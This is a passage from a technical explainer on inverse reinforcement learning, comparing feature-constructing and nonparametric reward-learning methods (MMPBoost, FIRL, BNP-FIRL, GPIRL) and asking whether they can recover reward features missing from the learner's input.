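# Nonparametric and feature-constructing inverse reinforcement learning, and whether they can recover features missing from the input

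## Learning a reward from behaviour, and three ways a feature can be missing

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm infers what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, a number that scores each situation, and the algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm starts with behaviour, such as a person driving a car or flying a model helicopter, and searches for a reward that would explain it. Ng and Russell first stated the problem formally in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

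The main reason to learn a reward from behaviour is that rewards are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the example of highway driving. A driver has to balance keeping a safe following distance, staying away from the kerb and pedestrians, maintaining a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. Although both could drive, they did not believe they could confidently state the right trade-off. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, similarly note that people who could never program a robot to do a task can often show it how.

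### The decision process and its inverse

Most work in the field, according to Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes the observed person's situation as a Markov decision process. Take a delivery robot that crosses a tiled floor while a caretaker steers it by remote control. The process then consists of:

- a set S of states, here the tiles on which the robot can stand;
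- a set A of actions, such as one step north or one step east;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s), which gives each state a number;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes early reward count for more than late reward.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything that governs how the robot moves. The reward is a function of the same state. A designer who leaves out something that governs movement will probably find out soon, because the robot ends up on the wrong tile. Leaving out something that matters only to the caretaker causes no such error.

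A policy π is a rule for choosing actions in each state, possibly at random. Its value from a state s is the discounted reward it collects on average:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

An optimal policy has the highest value from every state. The quantity Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner receives the states, the actions, the transition function, the discount factor and a set of demonstrations, which are sequences of states and actions that the demonstrator produced. It has to return a reward R that explains the demonstrations. Too many rewards meet this requirement. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it trivially explains any behaviour. Every practical method therefore restricts the form of the reward and makes an assumption about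 how a reward leads to behaviour.

### A weighted list of features

The usual restriction is that the reward is a weighted sum,

r(s) = w·f(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + w_k f_k(s).

Here f(s) is a list of k numbers, called features, that describe the state s, and w is a list of weights. For the robot, f might have two features. The first is 1 on wet tiles and 0 elsewhere, and the second is 1 on narrow tiles and 0 elsewhere. In Abbeel and Ng's driving task, the features include whether the car has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane. The designer supplies f, so the learner infers only w from the demonstrations.

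That division of labour greatly reduces the data needed. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) studied the routes of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, on a road network with more than 300,000 segments. Learning a separate reward for each segment would have meant estimating more than 300,000 values from about 13,000 trips. They instead described each segment with 22 counts covering its road type, speed, number of lanes and the turns involved, and learned a weight for each count. A weight on left turns, for example, also applies to streets that no driver in the data took.

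The weighted sum has a mathematical convenience too. Write μ(π) for the discounted total of each feature that a policy collects on average:

μ(π) = E[ f(s₀) + γf(s₁) + γ²f(s₂) + … ].

The value of π is then w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature totals have the same value whatever the weights are, so a learner that matches the demonstrator's totals does as well as the demonstrator even if its own weights are wrong. Abbeel and Ng based their algorithm on this fact and stated that the algorithm need not recover the true reward. The number of demonstrations their guarantee requires grows with k, the number of features, and not with the number of states.

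A weighted sum of features requires someone to know which features to include. Prior knowledge enters through the features, as Arora and Doshi put it, and the accuracy of the result is sensitive to how well they cover what the demonstrator cares about. They also count designing features by hand as an engineering burden. The weighted sum is still in use, for example in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on teaching robots. Its features may come from a designer, from training or from a language model that reads a description of the task, but the method takes a set of candidate features as given.

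### How a reward turns into behaviour

The second ingredient is the behavioural model, the learner's assumption about how a reward produces actions. The simplest model assumes that the demonstrator always acts optimally. But people make mistakes, and under this model a single mistake rules out the true reward.

A common alternative is the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

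P(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q\*(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all actions b available in s. The number β says how reliable the demonstrator is. Suppose two steps are open to the caretaker and one is better by a value of 1. With β = 1 the caretaker takes the better step 73% of the time, with β = 5 more than 99% of the time, and with β = 0 the choice is a coin toss.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the exponential to whole paths instead of single steps. Many distributions over paths reproduce the demonstrator's average feature totals. They chose the one with the greatest entropy, which is the most evenly spread, on the grounds that any other would express a preference that the totals do not support. In a world without chance, the result is

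P(path) = exp( Σ_t w·f(s_t) ) / Z,

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities add to one. Fitting w means comparing the demonstrator's feature totals with the totals the model predicts, and adjusting the weights until they agree.

The two models can predict different behaviour from the same reward. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share a first step. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann model divides the probability at the first fork, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. The difference was modest on the taxi data. The path model's predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3% for the Boltzmann model and 72.4% for simply picking the fastest route. Learning weights on the road features therefore added about five points, and changing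 the behavioural model added another one and a half.

For worlds with chance in them there is a version called maximum causal entropy, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described as the most popular formulation at that date. Its demonstrator maximises

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + α H(π(s_t)) ) ],

where H is the entropy of the choice at each state and α sets how much randomness is worth. (R can depend on the action and the next state as well; nothing about missing features turns on that.)

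People use all of these noisy models because they tolerate imperfect choices, but they also tolerate gaps in what the learner's reward can represent. If the caretaker makes a detour for a reason the reward cannot represent, the detour counts only as an unlikely choice and does not contradict the model.

### Bayesian inference and the reward class

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the Boltzmann model to work inside Bayes' rule. They start from a prior P(R), a probability distribution over reward functions before any data, and update it on the observed state-action pairs (s₁, a₁), …, (s_n, a_n):

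P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(a_n | s_n, R).

The answer is a distribution over rewards rather than one reward, which suits a problem with many solutions. If a single policy is needed, the optimal policy for the average reward under this distribution provably has the smallest expected loss.

Their reward is a table with one number per state, not a weighted sum of features, and the prior describes what those numbers tend to look like. A uniform prior represents ignorance. A Gaussian or Laplace prior suits problems where most states hardly matter, and a Beta prior suits planning tasks with a few valuable goals among many poor states. These priors all treat the rewards of different states as independent. For adventure games they used a prior that links neighbouring states, since whether a door is locked seldom matters to the value of picking up the treasure. Gaussian-process rewards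 extend that idea by linking states whose features are similar.

Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, so if the prior gives no weight to any reward resembling the true one, the posterior won't either, however many demonstrations there are. Non-Bayesian methods have the same limitation, since a method that searches over weighted sums can only return a weighted sum. A method's *reward class* is the set of all reward functions it can return. For the linear method this is every weighted sum of the k features, and for Ramachandran and Amir's table it is every function of the state.

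The reward class depends on the *input representation*, which is the description of each state that the reward learner receives. The linear learner receives f(s), while the table learner receives the identity of the state. Enlarging the class without changing the input allows more complicated functions of the same information, so the benefit is limited. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) argues that a finite feature list restricts the rewards a robot can learn, whether the reward function applied to those features is a weighted sum or a neural network. Arora and Doshi similarly end their review of methods that build their own features by remarking that all of them apply only where the feature space is rich enough to express the reward.

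### Three gaps on a tiled floor

A feature can be missing in quite different ways. In the earlier robot example, the states are tiles, and the feature list records only whether a tile is wet and whether it is narrow.

**A missing combination.** The caretaker drives over wet tiles where there is room and over narrow tiles where the floor is dry, but goes round tiles that are both wet and narrow, because the robot slides into the wall there. The true reward is −1 on wet, narrow tiles and 0 everywhere else. No weighted sum of the two features matches this. The two weights must add up to −1 to give wet, narrow tiles the right reward, so at least one of them is −0.5 or lower, and the learned reward then penalises tiles with only that feature, which the caretaker is willing to cross. Adding a third feature, "wet and narrow", solves the problem, and it can be computed from the two already in the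 input. Some methods construct such conjunctions themselves.

**An unlisted part of the state.** The caretaker also keeps off a strip of tiles by the archive door, because the building's owner wants it clear. Those tiles are dry and wide, like hundreds of others. The decision process includes their position, since predicting where a step leads requires it, but the feature list does not. Any reward computed only from "wet" and "narrow" is therefore the same for the strip as for other dry, wide floor, however elaborate the computation. Giving the reward learner position as an input fixes this without a new sensor, and Ramachandran and Amir's table includes position from the start. But the learner must then estimate a separate number for every tile, and a penalty on the seventh tile of the third row is of no use in another building.

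**The feature is missing from the state.** On some evenings a person is asleep behind one of the walls, and the caretaker takes the long way round so the robot's wheels don't wake them. Neither the feature list nor the state records this. The tile beside the wall is the same state every evening, so a reward table with one number per tile gives it the same reward whether or not someone is asleep. Standard theory offers little help because it takes the states as given. Skalse and Abate note that the learner generally has to know the states and actions, since a policy maps states to actions. Real data sets have similar gaps. Ziebart and colleagues collected taxi trips at all times of day, but their states are road segments and none of the 22 counts gives the hour. If a driver avoids a bridge only at rush hour, their model can't represent that.

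An *absent feature* is something the true reward depends on that cannot be computed from the input representation. The sleeper is one example. The position of the archive strip is another while the learner receives only "wet" and "narrow", but it stops being absent once it is added to the input. The combination "wet and narrow" is not an absent feature, because it can be computed from those two inputs.

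Which of the last two cases applies can depend on the data. If somebody sleeps behind that wall every night, position predicts the sleeper perfectly, and a learner with a number for each tile will penalise the tiles next to the wall. Position has then become a *proxy*, a feature in the input that takes over the weight of something it is correlated with, and the robot will behave correctly only until the sleeper changes rooms.

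Whether that counts as success depends on what the reward was for. The penalty on the tiles may be good enough if the robot only has to copy the caretaker in this building, but it is the wrong thing to have learned if the aim is to find out what the caretaker values or to send the robot elsewhere. Quite different rewards can produce the same behaviour, so comparing the learned and true rewards number by number would not settle the matter. The more usual measure is the *expected value difference*, which is the value lost, under the true reward, by following the policy that is optimal for the learned one. It has to be reported together with the environment the robot is operating in, because the proxy scores perfectly in one building and may do badly in the next.

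Abbeel and Ng gave an early guarantee for imperfect feature lists. If the true reward is w·f(s) + ε(s), where ε(s) is the part the features cannot express, their algorithm falls short of the demonstrator by at most an amount proportional to the largest value of |ε(s)|. This is reassuring when ε is small. For wet, narrow tiles, the best weights (−1/3 each) leave an error of a third of the penalty. If the archive strip carries the same penalty of −1, the error there is the full penalty, because both features are zero on those tiles and no weights can change the sum. The sleeper does not fit the formula, because ε depends only on the state, which is the same whether or not anyone is asleep.

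So a larger reward class could in principle help a great deal with the first kind of gap, but it is much less obvious how it could help with the other two. Gaussian-process, Bayesian nonparametric and feature-building methods all enlarge the class in some way. Which of the three gaps do they repair, and with what guarantee?

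## Building new features out of supplied ones

Three algorithms from 2006 to 2013 directly remedy a missing combination, such as "wet and narrow", by building the feature themselves. Each takes the *component features* that a designer supplies and computes *composite features* from them while learning the reward. MMPBoost builds its composites by training classifiers, FIRL by growing a decision tree, and BNP-FIRL by drawing logical formulas from a probability distribution.

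### MMPBoost: learning from the wrong path

MMPBoost grew out of Maximum Margin Planning (MMP), a method for teaching robots to plan paths by example. MMP works with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and treats the cost of a state as a weighted sum of supplied features. It looks for weights that make the demonstrated path cheaper than any other, by a margin that grows with how far the other path strays. For a single demonstration it minimises

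cost(demonstrated path) − min over all paths μ of [ cost(μ) − loss(μ) ] + (λ/2)‖w‖².

Here loss(μ) counts the steps of μ that lie off the demonstrated path, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. Subtracting the loss during training lowers the cost of paths that stray from the demonstration. If the demonstrated path still has the lowest cost, then its original cost is lower than any other path's by at least that path's loss.

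Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2006), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, thought the fixed feature list was arguably the most restrictive assumption in MMP, and noted how much effort people put into choosing the features well. Their algorithm lengthens the list as it goes, by repeating five steps:

1. Fit the weights to the current features and compute the cost of every state, with the loss subtracted.
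2. Run the planner on those costs. If the features can't express the demonstrator's reasons, its path will probably differ a good deal from the demonstrated one.
3. Collect the component features of the states along the planner's path and label them +1. Label those along the demonstrated path −1.
4. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
5. Apply the classifier to every state on every map, and add its output to the list as a new feature.

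Suppose the robot's planner takes a short path over a few tiles that are both wet and narrow, while the caretaker took a longer path over tiles that were wet or narrow but never both. The classifier is typically a small decision tree, a flow chart of yes/no tests. It can separate the two paths by testing for "wet" and then for "narrow", and its output is the feature the designer left out.

In the first MMPBoost experiment, a teacher drew paths on an aerial photograph. The learner received only the brightness of each point, five blurred copies of the photograph and a constant. Linear MMP could make almost no use of these features, so it assigned a high cost nearly everywhere and planned straight paths. The first feature that MMPBoost built was largely a road detector. On a held-out part of the landscape, MMPBoost's paths were much closer to the human ones than linear MMP's were. MMPBoost also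 outperformed a version of linear MMP that had extra features engineers had designed for such images.

The learner could estimate whether a point lay on a road from the brightness of the point and its surroundings, which it had been given. It therefore did not recover a missing feature, even though nobody had put "road" into the input. The road detector is a more impressive combination of supplied features than "wet and narrow". Ratliff and colleagues also point out that the algorithm had the same picture as the teacher in this experiment.

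Their second experiment dropped that condition. An experienced operator steered a large robot through rough country from behind and to one side, using his own eyes and his knowledge of the terrain, while the learner had only the robot's laser scanners and cameras. The researchers made up for much of this difference themselves. They scored only the next 10 metres of each path and, for the ground beyond that, added costs from a separate planner that used overhead images, to stand in for what the operator knew. The operator also tried to react to unexpected obstacles, such as parked vehicles, only once they were roughly within range of the robot's local map. MMPBoost started from the feature maps that engineers had already built for the robot. After a few rounds on 301 examples, its average loss fell below that of a cost system tuned over weeks of field tests. This is good evidence that composite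 features are useful, but we can learn little from it about information the robot could not sense, because the experimenters had tried to keep such information out of the demonstrations or supply it by another route.

A third experiment, on walking robots, may show the effect of leaving such a gap unfilled. The demonstrator was a slow, accurate program that plans every footstep, and MMPBoost learned a two-dimensional cost map from the terrain heights so that a fast planner could imitate the body's path. The researchers then used the fast planner to guide the slow one. In the setting they describe as common in practice, this cut the search by an average factor of 10.6 for a two-legged robot, compared with guidance by straight-line distance, but only 2.2 for a four-legged one. They believed that orientation matters more in planning for the four-legged robot. If so, a better two-dimensional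 map would not fix the problem, because each cell has one cost whichever way the robot faces.

The same group later moved on to LEARCH, a family of algorithms that Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell describe in *Learning to Search* as simpler than MMPBoost and better in experiments. LEARCH treats the cost as one function c of the component features and adjusts that function directly by functional gradient descent, instead of re-fitting weights over a growing list of features. In each round a regression raises c at the feature values along the planner's path and lowers it at those along the demonstrated path. Adjusting the logarithm of the cost keeps every cost positive, as fast path planners require.

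Suppose that at the archive door the planner goes straight across the strip, over five dry, wide tiles, while the caretaker's detour covers nine. All fourteen tiles have identical features, so LEARCH raises c five times and lowers it nine times at the same point. The cost of dry, wide floor therefore falls throughout the building. This lowers the cost of every kind of detour, but the strip still has the same cost as any other dry, wide floor.

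### FIRL: a tree over many candidate features

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) presents FIRL, an algorithm that builds features from simpler ones. The designer supplies a large collection of component features, most of which may be irrelevant, and FIRL finds the relevant ones and combines them. A component feature assigns an integer to each state, such as the number of metres to the nearest wall. FIRL starts with no composite features and alternates between an optimisation step and a fitting step.

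The optimisation step chooses one reward number per state by solving

minimise ‖R − P_Φ R‖², subject to every demonstrated action being optimal under R,

where Φ is the current set of composite features and P_Φ R is the reward closest to R that a weighted sum of them can express. R is therefore allowed to depart from what the present features can express, but only as far as the demonstrations force it to.

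The fitting step then grows a regression tree to find features that would explain R. The tree splits the states by tests on component features and assigns each final group, or leaf, a single reward. For the robot, the tree might split first on "wet" and then split the wet tiles on "narrow", giving three leaves for dry tiles, wet wide tiles, and wet narrow tiles. Each leaf becomes a composite feature, the conjunction of the tests on the path to it, and the next optimisation step uses the new set. Arora and Doshi describe the aim as a minimal tree whose reward is still consistent with the demonstrated behaviour.

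The tree has a practical advantage over a table with one number per tile, because a penalty on "wet and narrow" also applies in other buildings. Levine and colleagues claim this kind of transfer for any new environment where the component features are well defined, so the designer's list of features also limits where the reward can be used.

In supplementary results, Levine and colleagues compare FIRL with MMPBoost on a simulated highway, using two invented drivers. The "lawful" driver avoids speeding in the right lane, and the "outlaw" avoids speeding near police cars. In the table below, misprediction is the percentage of choices on which the learned policy differs from the driver's. Feature distance measures how much the features encountered along the way differ from the driver's, and speed is the average speed. MMPBoost (S) starts with only one feature, an indicator for driving at speed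 1, and can add others through its classifiers. MMPBoost (L) starts with an indicator for the middle lane instead.

| Method | Lawful: misprediction | Lawful: feature distance | Lawful: speed | Outlaw: misprediction | Outlaw: feature distance | Outlaw: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver to be imitated | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
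| MMPBoost (S) | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost (L) | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 | 25.6% | 0.067 | 1.795 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

Misprediction rates don't distinguish the better methods well. FIRL picks a different action from the driver more than a fifth of the time, and linear MMP is only three or four percentage points worse. The methods differ far more in the other columns. FIRL's feature distance is about a quarter of MMP's, and its car keeps up with the driver, while the MMP and MMPBoost cars go a short way and then slow to a crawl. No single column is enough to judge a method, though. MMPBoost (S) matches the lawful driver's average speed to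 three decimal places, but in the videos it sometimes speeds in the right lane.

Boosting added almost nothing to MMP here, although in the earlier experiment it had learned to identify roads from brightness. Levine and colleagues attribute this to the large number of irrelevant features, since MMPBoost cannot leave features out. They also note that its classifiers use only the states on two paths, while FIRL's optimisation step covers the whole state space. Both explanations are plausible, but Levine and colleagues designed the winning method themselves, and their table has no error bars. They did try a range of settings for MMPBoost before reporting representative ones, which counts in their favour.

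Everything the drivers cared about (speed, lane and police cars) was available to the learners. The highway results are therefore evidence about how well the learners find and combine relevant features from a long list, not about how they perform when a relevant feature is missing.

### BNP-FIRL: a prior over logical formulas

FIRL returns one set of composite features, with no measure of uncertainty about them. Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put a prior on the composite features and updated it by Bayes' rule. "Nonparametric" here means that the number of composites is not fixed in advance.

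They are unusually explicit about what the designer has to provide, making the "small assumption" that the supplied list "includes all the relevant indicators that may possibly influence determining the rewards". In the caretaker's building that would be a large assumption, because somebody would have to think of the archive door and the sleeper before learning began.

Given M yes/no component features, BNP-FIRL describes K composites with three arrays of zeros and ones:

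- x has one entry per component feature, and x_m = 0 switches feature m off everywhere;
- Z has M rows and K columns, and Z_mk = 1 means that composite k uses feature m;
- U has the same shape, and U_mk = 0 means that composite k uses the negation of feature m.

Composite φ_k is the conjunction of all features with x_m = 1 and Z_mk = 1, where each feature is negated if U_mk = 0. If feature 1 is "wet", feature 2 is "narrow", and x_1 = x_2 = 1, then a column (1, 1) in Z and (1, 1) in U gives "wet and narrow", while (1, 1) in Z and (1, 0) in U gives "wet and not narrow". The reward is the weighted sum of the composites, r = Σ_k w_k φ_k.

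The prior on Z has to allow any number of columns while favouring few. Choi and Kim used the Indian buffet process, which imagines customers choosing from a buffet with infinitely many dishes. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, on average α. The mth customer takes each previously tried dish with probability ζ/m, where ζ is the number of earlier customers who took it, and then tries some new dishes, on average α/m. In BNP-FIRL the customers are component features and the dishes are composites. A component feature can therefore belong to several composites at once, whereas a Dirichlet process mixture sorts each item into a single group.

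The expected number of composites under this prior is α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M). One of Choi and Kim's test problems, a simulated highway like the one above, has M = 31 component features: four for speed, three for lane and 24 for distances to other vehicles. With α = 1, the expected number of composites is about four. The 31 features have more than 600 trillion possible conjunctions, so narrowing them down depends mostly on the prior.

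In the rest of the prior, each entry of U is a fair coin toss, and the entries of x share one probability of being switched on. That probability has its own Beta prior, which the user can set to favour short lists. The behavioural model is the Boltzmann model.

No formula gives the resulting posterior directly, so BNP-FIRL samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a procedure that makes many small random changes and keeps them at rates that reproduce the desired distribution. One pass goes as follows:

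1. For each component feature, redraw its switch x_m, weighing how well the demonstrations fit with the feature on or off against how many other features are on.
2. Redraw each entry of U according to the fit alone, since the prior is a coin toss.
3. Redraw each entry Z_mk for composites that contain other features. If n other features belong to composite k, the prior odds of including feature m are n to M − n.
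4. For each component feature, propose a few new composites containing it. Accept them with certainty if they improve the fit, and otherwise with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old.
5. Propose a small random change to each weight, and accept or reject it in a similar way, this time taking account of the prior on weights.

The odds in step 3 keep formulas short. With 31 component features and a composite that already contains two others, the prior odds of adding another are 2 to 29, so the demonstrations must be 14.5 times as likely under the longer formula for the sampler to have an even chance of including the feature. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, because checking the fit of each changed reward requires computing Q\* for it, which means solving the whole decision process again. One pass over 31 features and four composites can require about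 300 such solutions.

Choi and Kim average the reward over all samples to predict behaviour. They display the composites from the most probable sample, because samples with different numbers of composites can't be sensibly averaged.

The first test of BNP-FIRL was on Objectworld, a grid scattered with coloured objects, where the true reward depended on the distances to objects of two colours. BNP-FIRL returned 4 composite features, compared with FIRL's 21, and had a lower expected value difference. Compared with GPIRL, the Gaussian-process method from *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011), BNP-FIRL did about as well when the demonstrators acted optimally and better when they sometimes acted at random. On the simulated highway, GPIRL did slightly better.

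Choi and Kim attribute their method's advantage over FIRL to FIRL's use of trees. Every state falls into exactly one leaf of a tree, so only one of FIRL's composite features can be active at a time, while theirs can overlap. Overlap helps when the reward is a sum of, say, ten independent penalties of different sizes. Ten overlapping features can express that reward, but a tree needs a leaf for each of the 1,024 combinations. The true reward in their Objectworld test, however, has only three regions, which a tree with three leaves would express exactly, so the lack of overlap can't be the whole reason that FIRL used 21 features. Its trees probably also fitted accidental patterns in the intermediate rewards.

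Even with every relevant feature in the list, the BNP-FIRL formula with the highest posterior probability included an irrelevant one. Two of the four features it found pick out exactly the good and bad regions of the true reward. The other two involve the distance to a third colour, which had no influence on that reward. With the published weights, the penalty in the bad region is about 18.8 close to an object of that colour and 11.0 farther away.

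### Nine conjunctions and four cells

In a conjunction, each component feature appears plain, appears negated or does not appear. M yes/no features therefore allow at most 3^M different conjunctions. For "wet" and "narrow" there are nine:

- the empty conjunction, which is true of every tile;
- wet; not wet; narrow; not narrow;
- wet and narrow; wet and not narrow; not wet and narrow; not wet and not narrow.

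The last four divide the floor into cells. Every tile belongs to exactly one cell, and the two features reveal nothing about a tile beyond its cell. A reward computed from the two features can therefore take at most four values, one per cell. Call them a, b, c and d. Then

r = a·[wet and narrow] + b·[wet and not narrow] + c·[not wet and narrow] + d·[not wet and not narrow],

where each bracket is 1 if the description fits the tile and 0 otherwise. Any choice of the four numbers is possible, so a weighted sum of conjunctions can reproduce every function of the inputs. The caretaker's reward has a = −1 and the rest 0. A caretaker who minds tiles with exactly one of the two properties has b = c = −1 and the rest 0. The other five conjunctions add convenience but no new functions, since "wet", for example, is the sum of the first two brackets.

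The same argument works for any M, with 2^M cells in place of four. Weighted sums of conjunctions can't distinguish states within a cell, because every conjunction has the same value throughout it. Replacing the formulas with a neural network or a Gaussian process over the same yes/no inputs can't extend the reward class. The archive strip shares the cell "not wet and not narrow" with most of the building, so none of these methods can give it a different reward from the rest of that cell.

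*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* objects that FIRL works only if conjunctions can express the reward, and *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) likewise notes FIRL's limited ability to represent nonlinear combinations. However, when the inputs are a finite list of yes/no features, conjunctions can express any reward defined on them, though they may need an enormous number of terms. The objection is fair for rewards that vary smoothly, such as one that declines with distance from a wall. That reward needs a separate step for each distance threshold on the list, and if distance is a real number, no finite set of steps will match it exactly.

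BNP-FIRL's prior gives some probability to every finite set of conjunctions, so if the weight prior allows any value, the method rules out no function of its inputs. The prior does affect how much evidence is needed before a complicated reward has a higher posterior probability than a simple one. This is a large practical benefit, but it concerns only the first of the three gaps in the tiled-floor example.

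### Taxis in San Francisco

Choi and Kim's last experiment used real drivers, whose true rewards are unknown. They took 500 trips by 10 cabs, 1,137 miles in all, from GPS records of San Francisco taxis and matched them to a network of 20,531 road segments. The component features they list cover road type, speed limit, number of lanes, whether the street is one-way, and turn angle. The reward is negative everywhere except at the destination, and all trips share the same features and weights.

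The researchers trained on four fifths of the trips and tested on the rest, rotating which fifth they held out. For each test trip, they used the learned reward to generate a route from start to destination. Turn accuracy is the share of correct choices at intersections, and route accuracy is the share of distance on the correct segments.

| Method | Turn accuracy | Route accuracy |
|---|---|---|
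| Shortest path | 77.06% | 32.91% |
| Weights set by counting how often drivers use each feature | 83.79% | 43.42% |
| Maximum entropy, component features only | 80.27% | 42.80% |
| Bayesian, component features only, most probable reward | 84.97% | 46.87% |
| BNP-FIRL, most probable reward | 86.22% | 48.42% |
| BNP-FIRL, average reward | 86.28% | 48.70% |

BNP-FIRL ranks first on both measures. FIRL and GPIRL are not in the comparison because they do not easily handle many trips that share one reward but have different destinations. The two rows for the most probable reward are the closest comparison, because they use the same behavioural model and differ mainly in whether the learner can build composites. They differ by 1.25 points in turns and 1.55 in distance. The standard errors on the distance figures are 0.92 and 0.54, so the gain in distance is about 1.5 times their combined standard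 error and does not clearly exceed chance.

Most of the improvement over the shortest path came from the component features alone. Consistent with this, six of the nine features in the final reward are single component features, one of them negated. The most interesting feature that combines components penalises turning on a highway unless the turn is a soft right, which is how drivers take an exit ramp.

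A route accuracy of about 49% doesn't show that half of what the drivers cared about is missing from the input, because other factors can lower the score even when no feature is missing. If two parallel streets suit a driver equally well and the driver alternates between them, a learner that knew the true reward would still choose the right street only half the time. One early mistake can also put a long stretch of the predicted route on the wrong street. In addition, the model uses one reward for ten drivers with different tastes, and the sampler may have missed good formulas. The percentage also isn't comparable to the roughly 79% that Ziebart and colleagues reported for Pittsburgh, because choosing the fastest route already scored 72% on their data, while choosing the shortest route scored 33% in San Francisco.

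A high score would not settle the question either. If every trip had taken place during rush hour, a model without time of day as a feature could predict these drivers' behavior very well but fail at night.

Relevant features may still be missing here. The listed component features don't include the time of day, traffic, or segment length. Unless length enters somewhere else, a short block and a long one of the same type get the same reward. Choi and Kim found that the drivers preferred primary streets to highways, and attributed this to the short trips, which averaged 2.27 miles. If they are right, the weight on highways partly reflects trip length, and a learner with no feature for trip length would apply the same weight to a 20-mile trip.

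The experiment shows only that the supplied features carry information about unseen trips and that the conjunctions the sampler found among them add a point or two. If missing features account for much of the remaining error, they are probably not simple combinations of the supplied ones. Rerunning the test with segment length or the hour added to the input would have been more informative about absent features than any refinement of the formulas, but the paper reports no such run.

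### After 2013

These algorithms are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still want short, readable rewards. *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaced the formulas with a neural network that maps state features to values, on the idea that its internal units could serve as richer composite features. According to *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, by 2022 most researchers had either returned to hand-written features or moved to deep networks that work from the raw state. That paper's own method collects direct human input about the relevant aspects of a task before learning a reward, so it does not rely on demonstrations alone.

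Later work returned to feature lists but generated them more automatically. In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) generate candidate features as polynomials of the state variables, such as position, velocity, their squares and their product. They keep the candidates whose totals along a path correlate with the path's probability. The recovered rewards reproduced expert behaviour on several control tasks. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) also builds nonlinear functions of the state. The paper describes its method as an advance over FIRL and BNP-FIRL because nobody has to supply relevant component features.

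That advance comes from a change of input. A learner that receives every state variable can use the robot's position to mark off the archive strip, but it still has no information about the sleeper.

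## Gaussian-process rewards

A Gaussian process can take a quantity such as the distance to a wall as input and learn a reward that changes gradually with it, whereas conjunctions of yes/no features can approximate such a reward only in steps.

### A distribution over functions

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, which is the bell curve extended to several variables. The mean is usually zero, and a *kernel* k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. The choice of kernel therefore determines which functions are considered plausible before any data are observed.

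For a single input, a common choice is

k(x, x′) = β exp( −½ λ (x − x′)² ).

Here β is the variance of the reward at any one input, and λ controls how quickly the correlation between two rewards falls as their inputs move apart. If x is the distance from the wall in metres and β = λ = 1, the rewards of two tiles have a correlation of 0.88 when their distances differ by half a metre and 0.01 when they differ by three metres. If we knew that the reward one metre from the wall was −1, our best guess would be −0.88 at 1.5 metres and about −0.01 at 4 metres. The standard deviation is 0.47 for the first guess and almost 1 for the second, so knowing the reward at one metre gives us practically no information about the reward at 4 metres.

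### GPIRL

In ordinary regression with a Gaussian process, the learner sees noisy values of the function it wants to learn. In inverse reinforcement learning nobody sees the reward, only the actions. GPIRL, which Levine and colleagues published in 2011, therefore treats some of the rewards themselves as unknowns and searches for the values that best explain the demonstrations:

1. Choose a set of *inducing points*, which are feature values at which the algorithm will estimate the reward directly. GPIRL uses the features of every state on the demonstrated paths, plus some states picked at random.
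2. Give the inducing points provisional rewards u, and give the kernel provisional parameters θ.
3. Compute the reward of every state from those values, as r = K_{r,u} K_{u,u}⁻¹ u. K_{u,u} holds the kernel's value for each pair of inducing points, and K_{r,u} its value for each pairing of a state with an inducing point.
4. Solve the decision process for r, which gives the probability of each demonstrated action.
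5. Adjust u and θ to raise the score below, and return to step 3.

The score has two parts:

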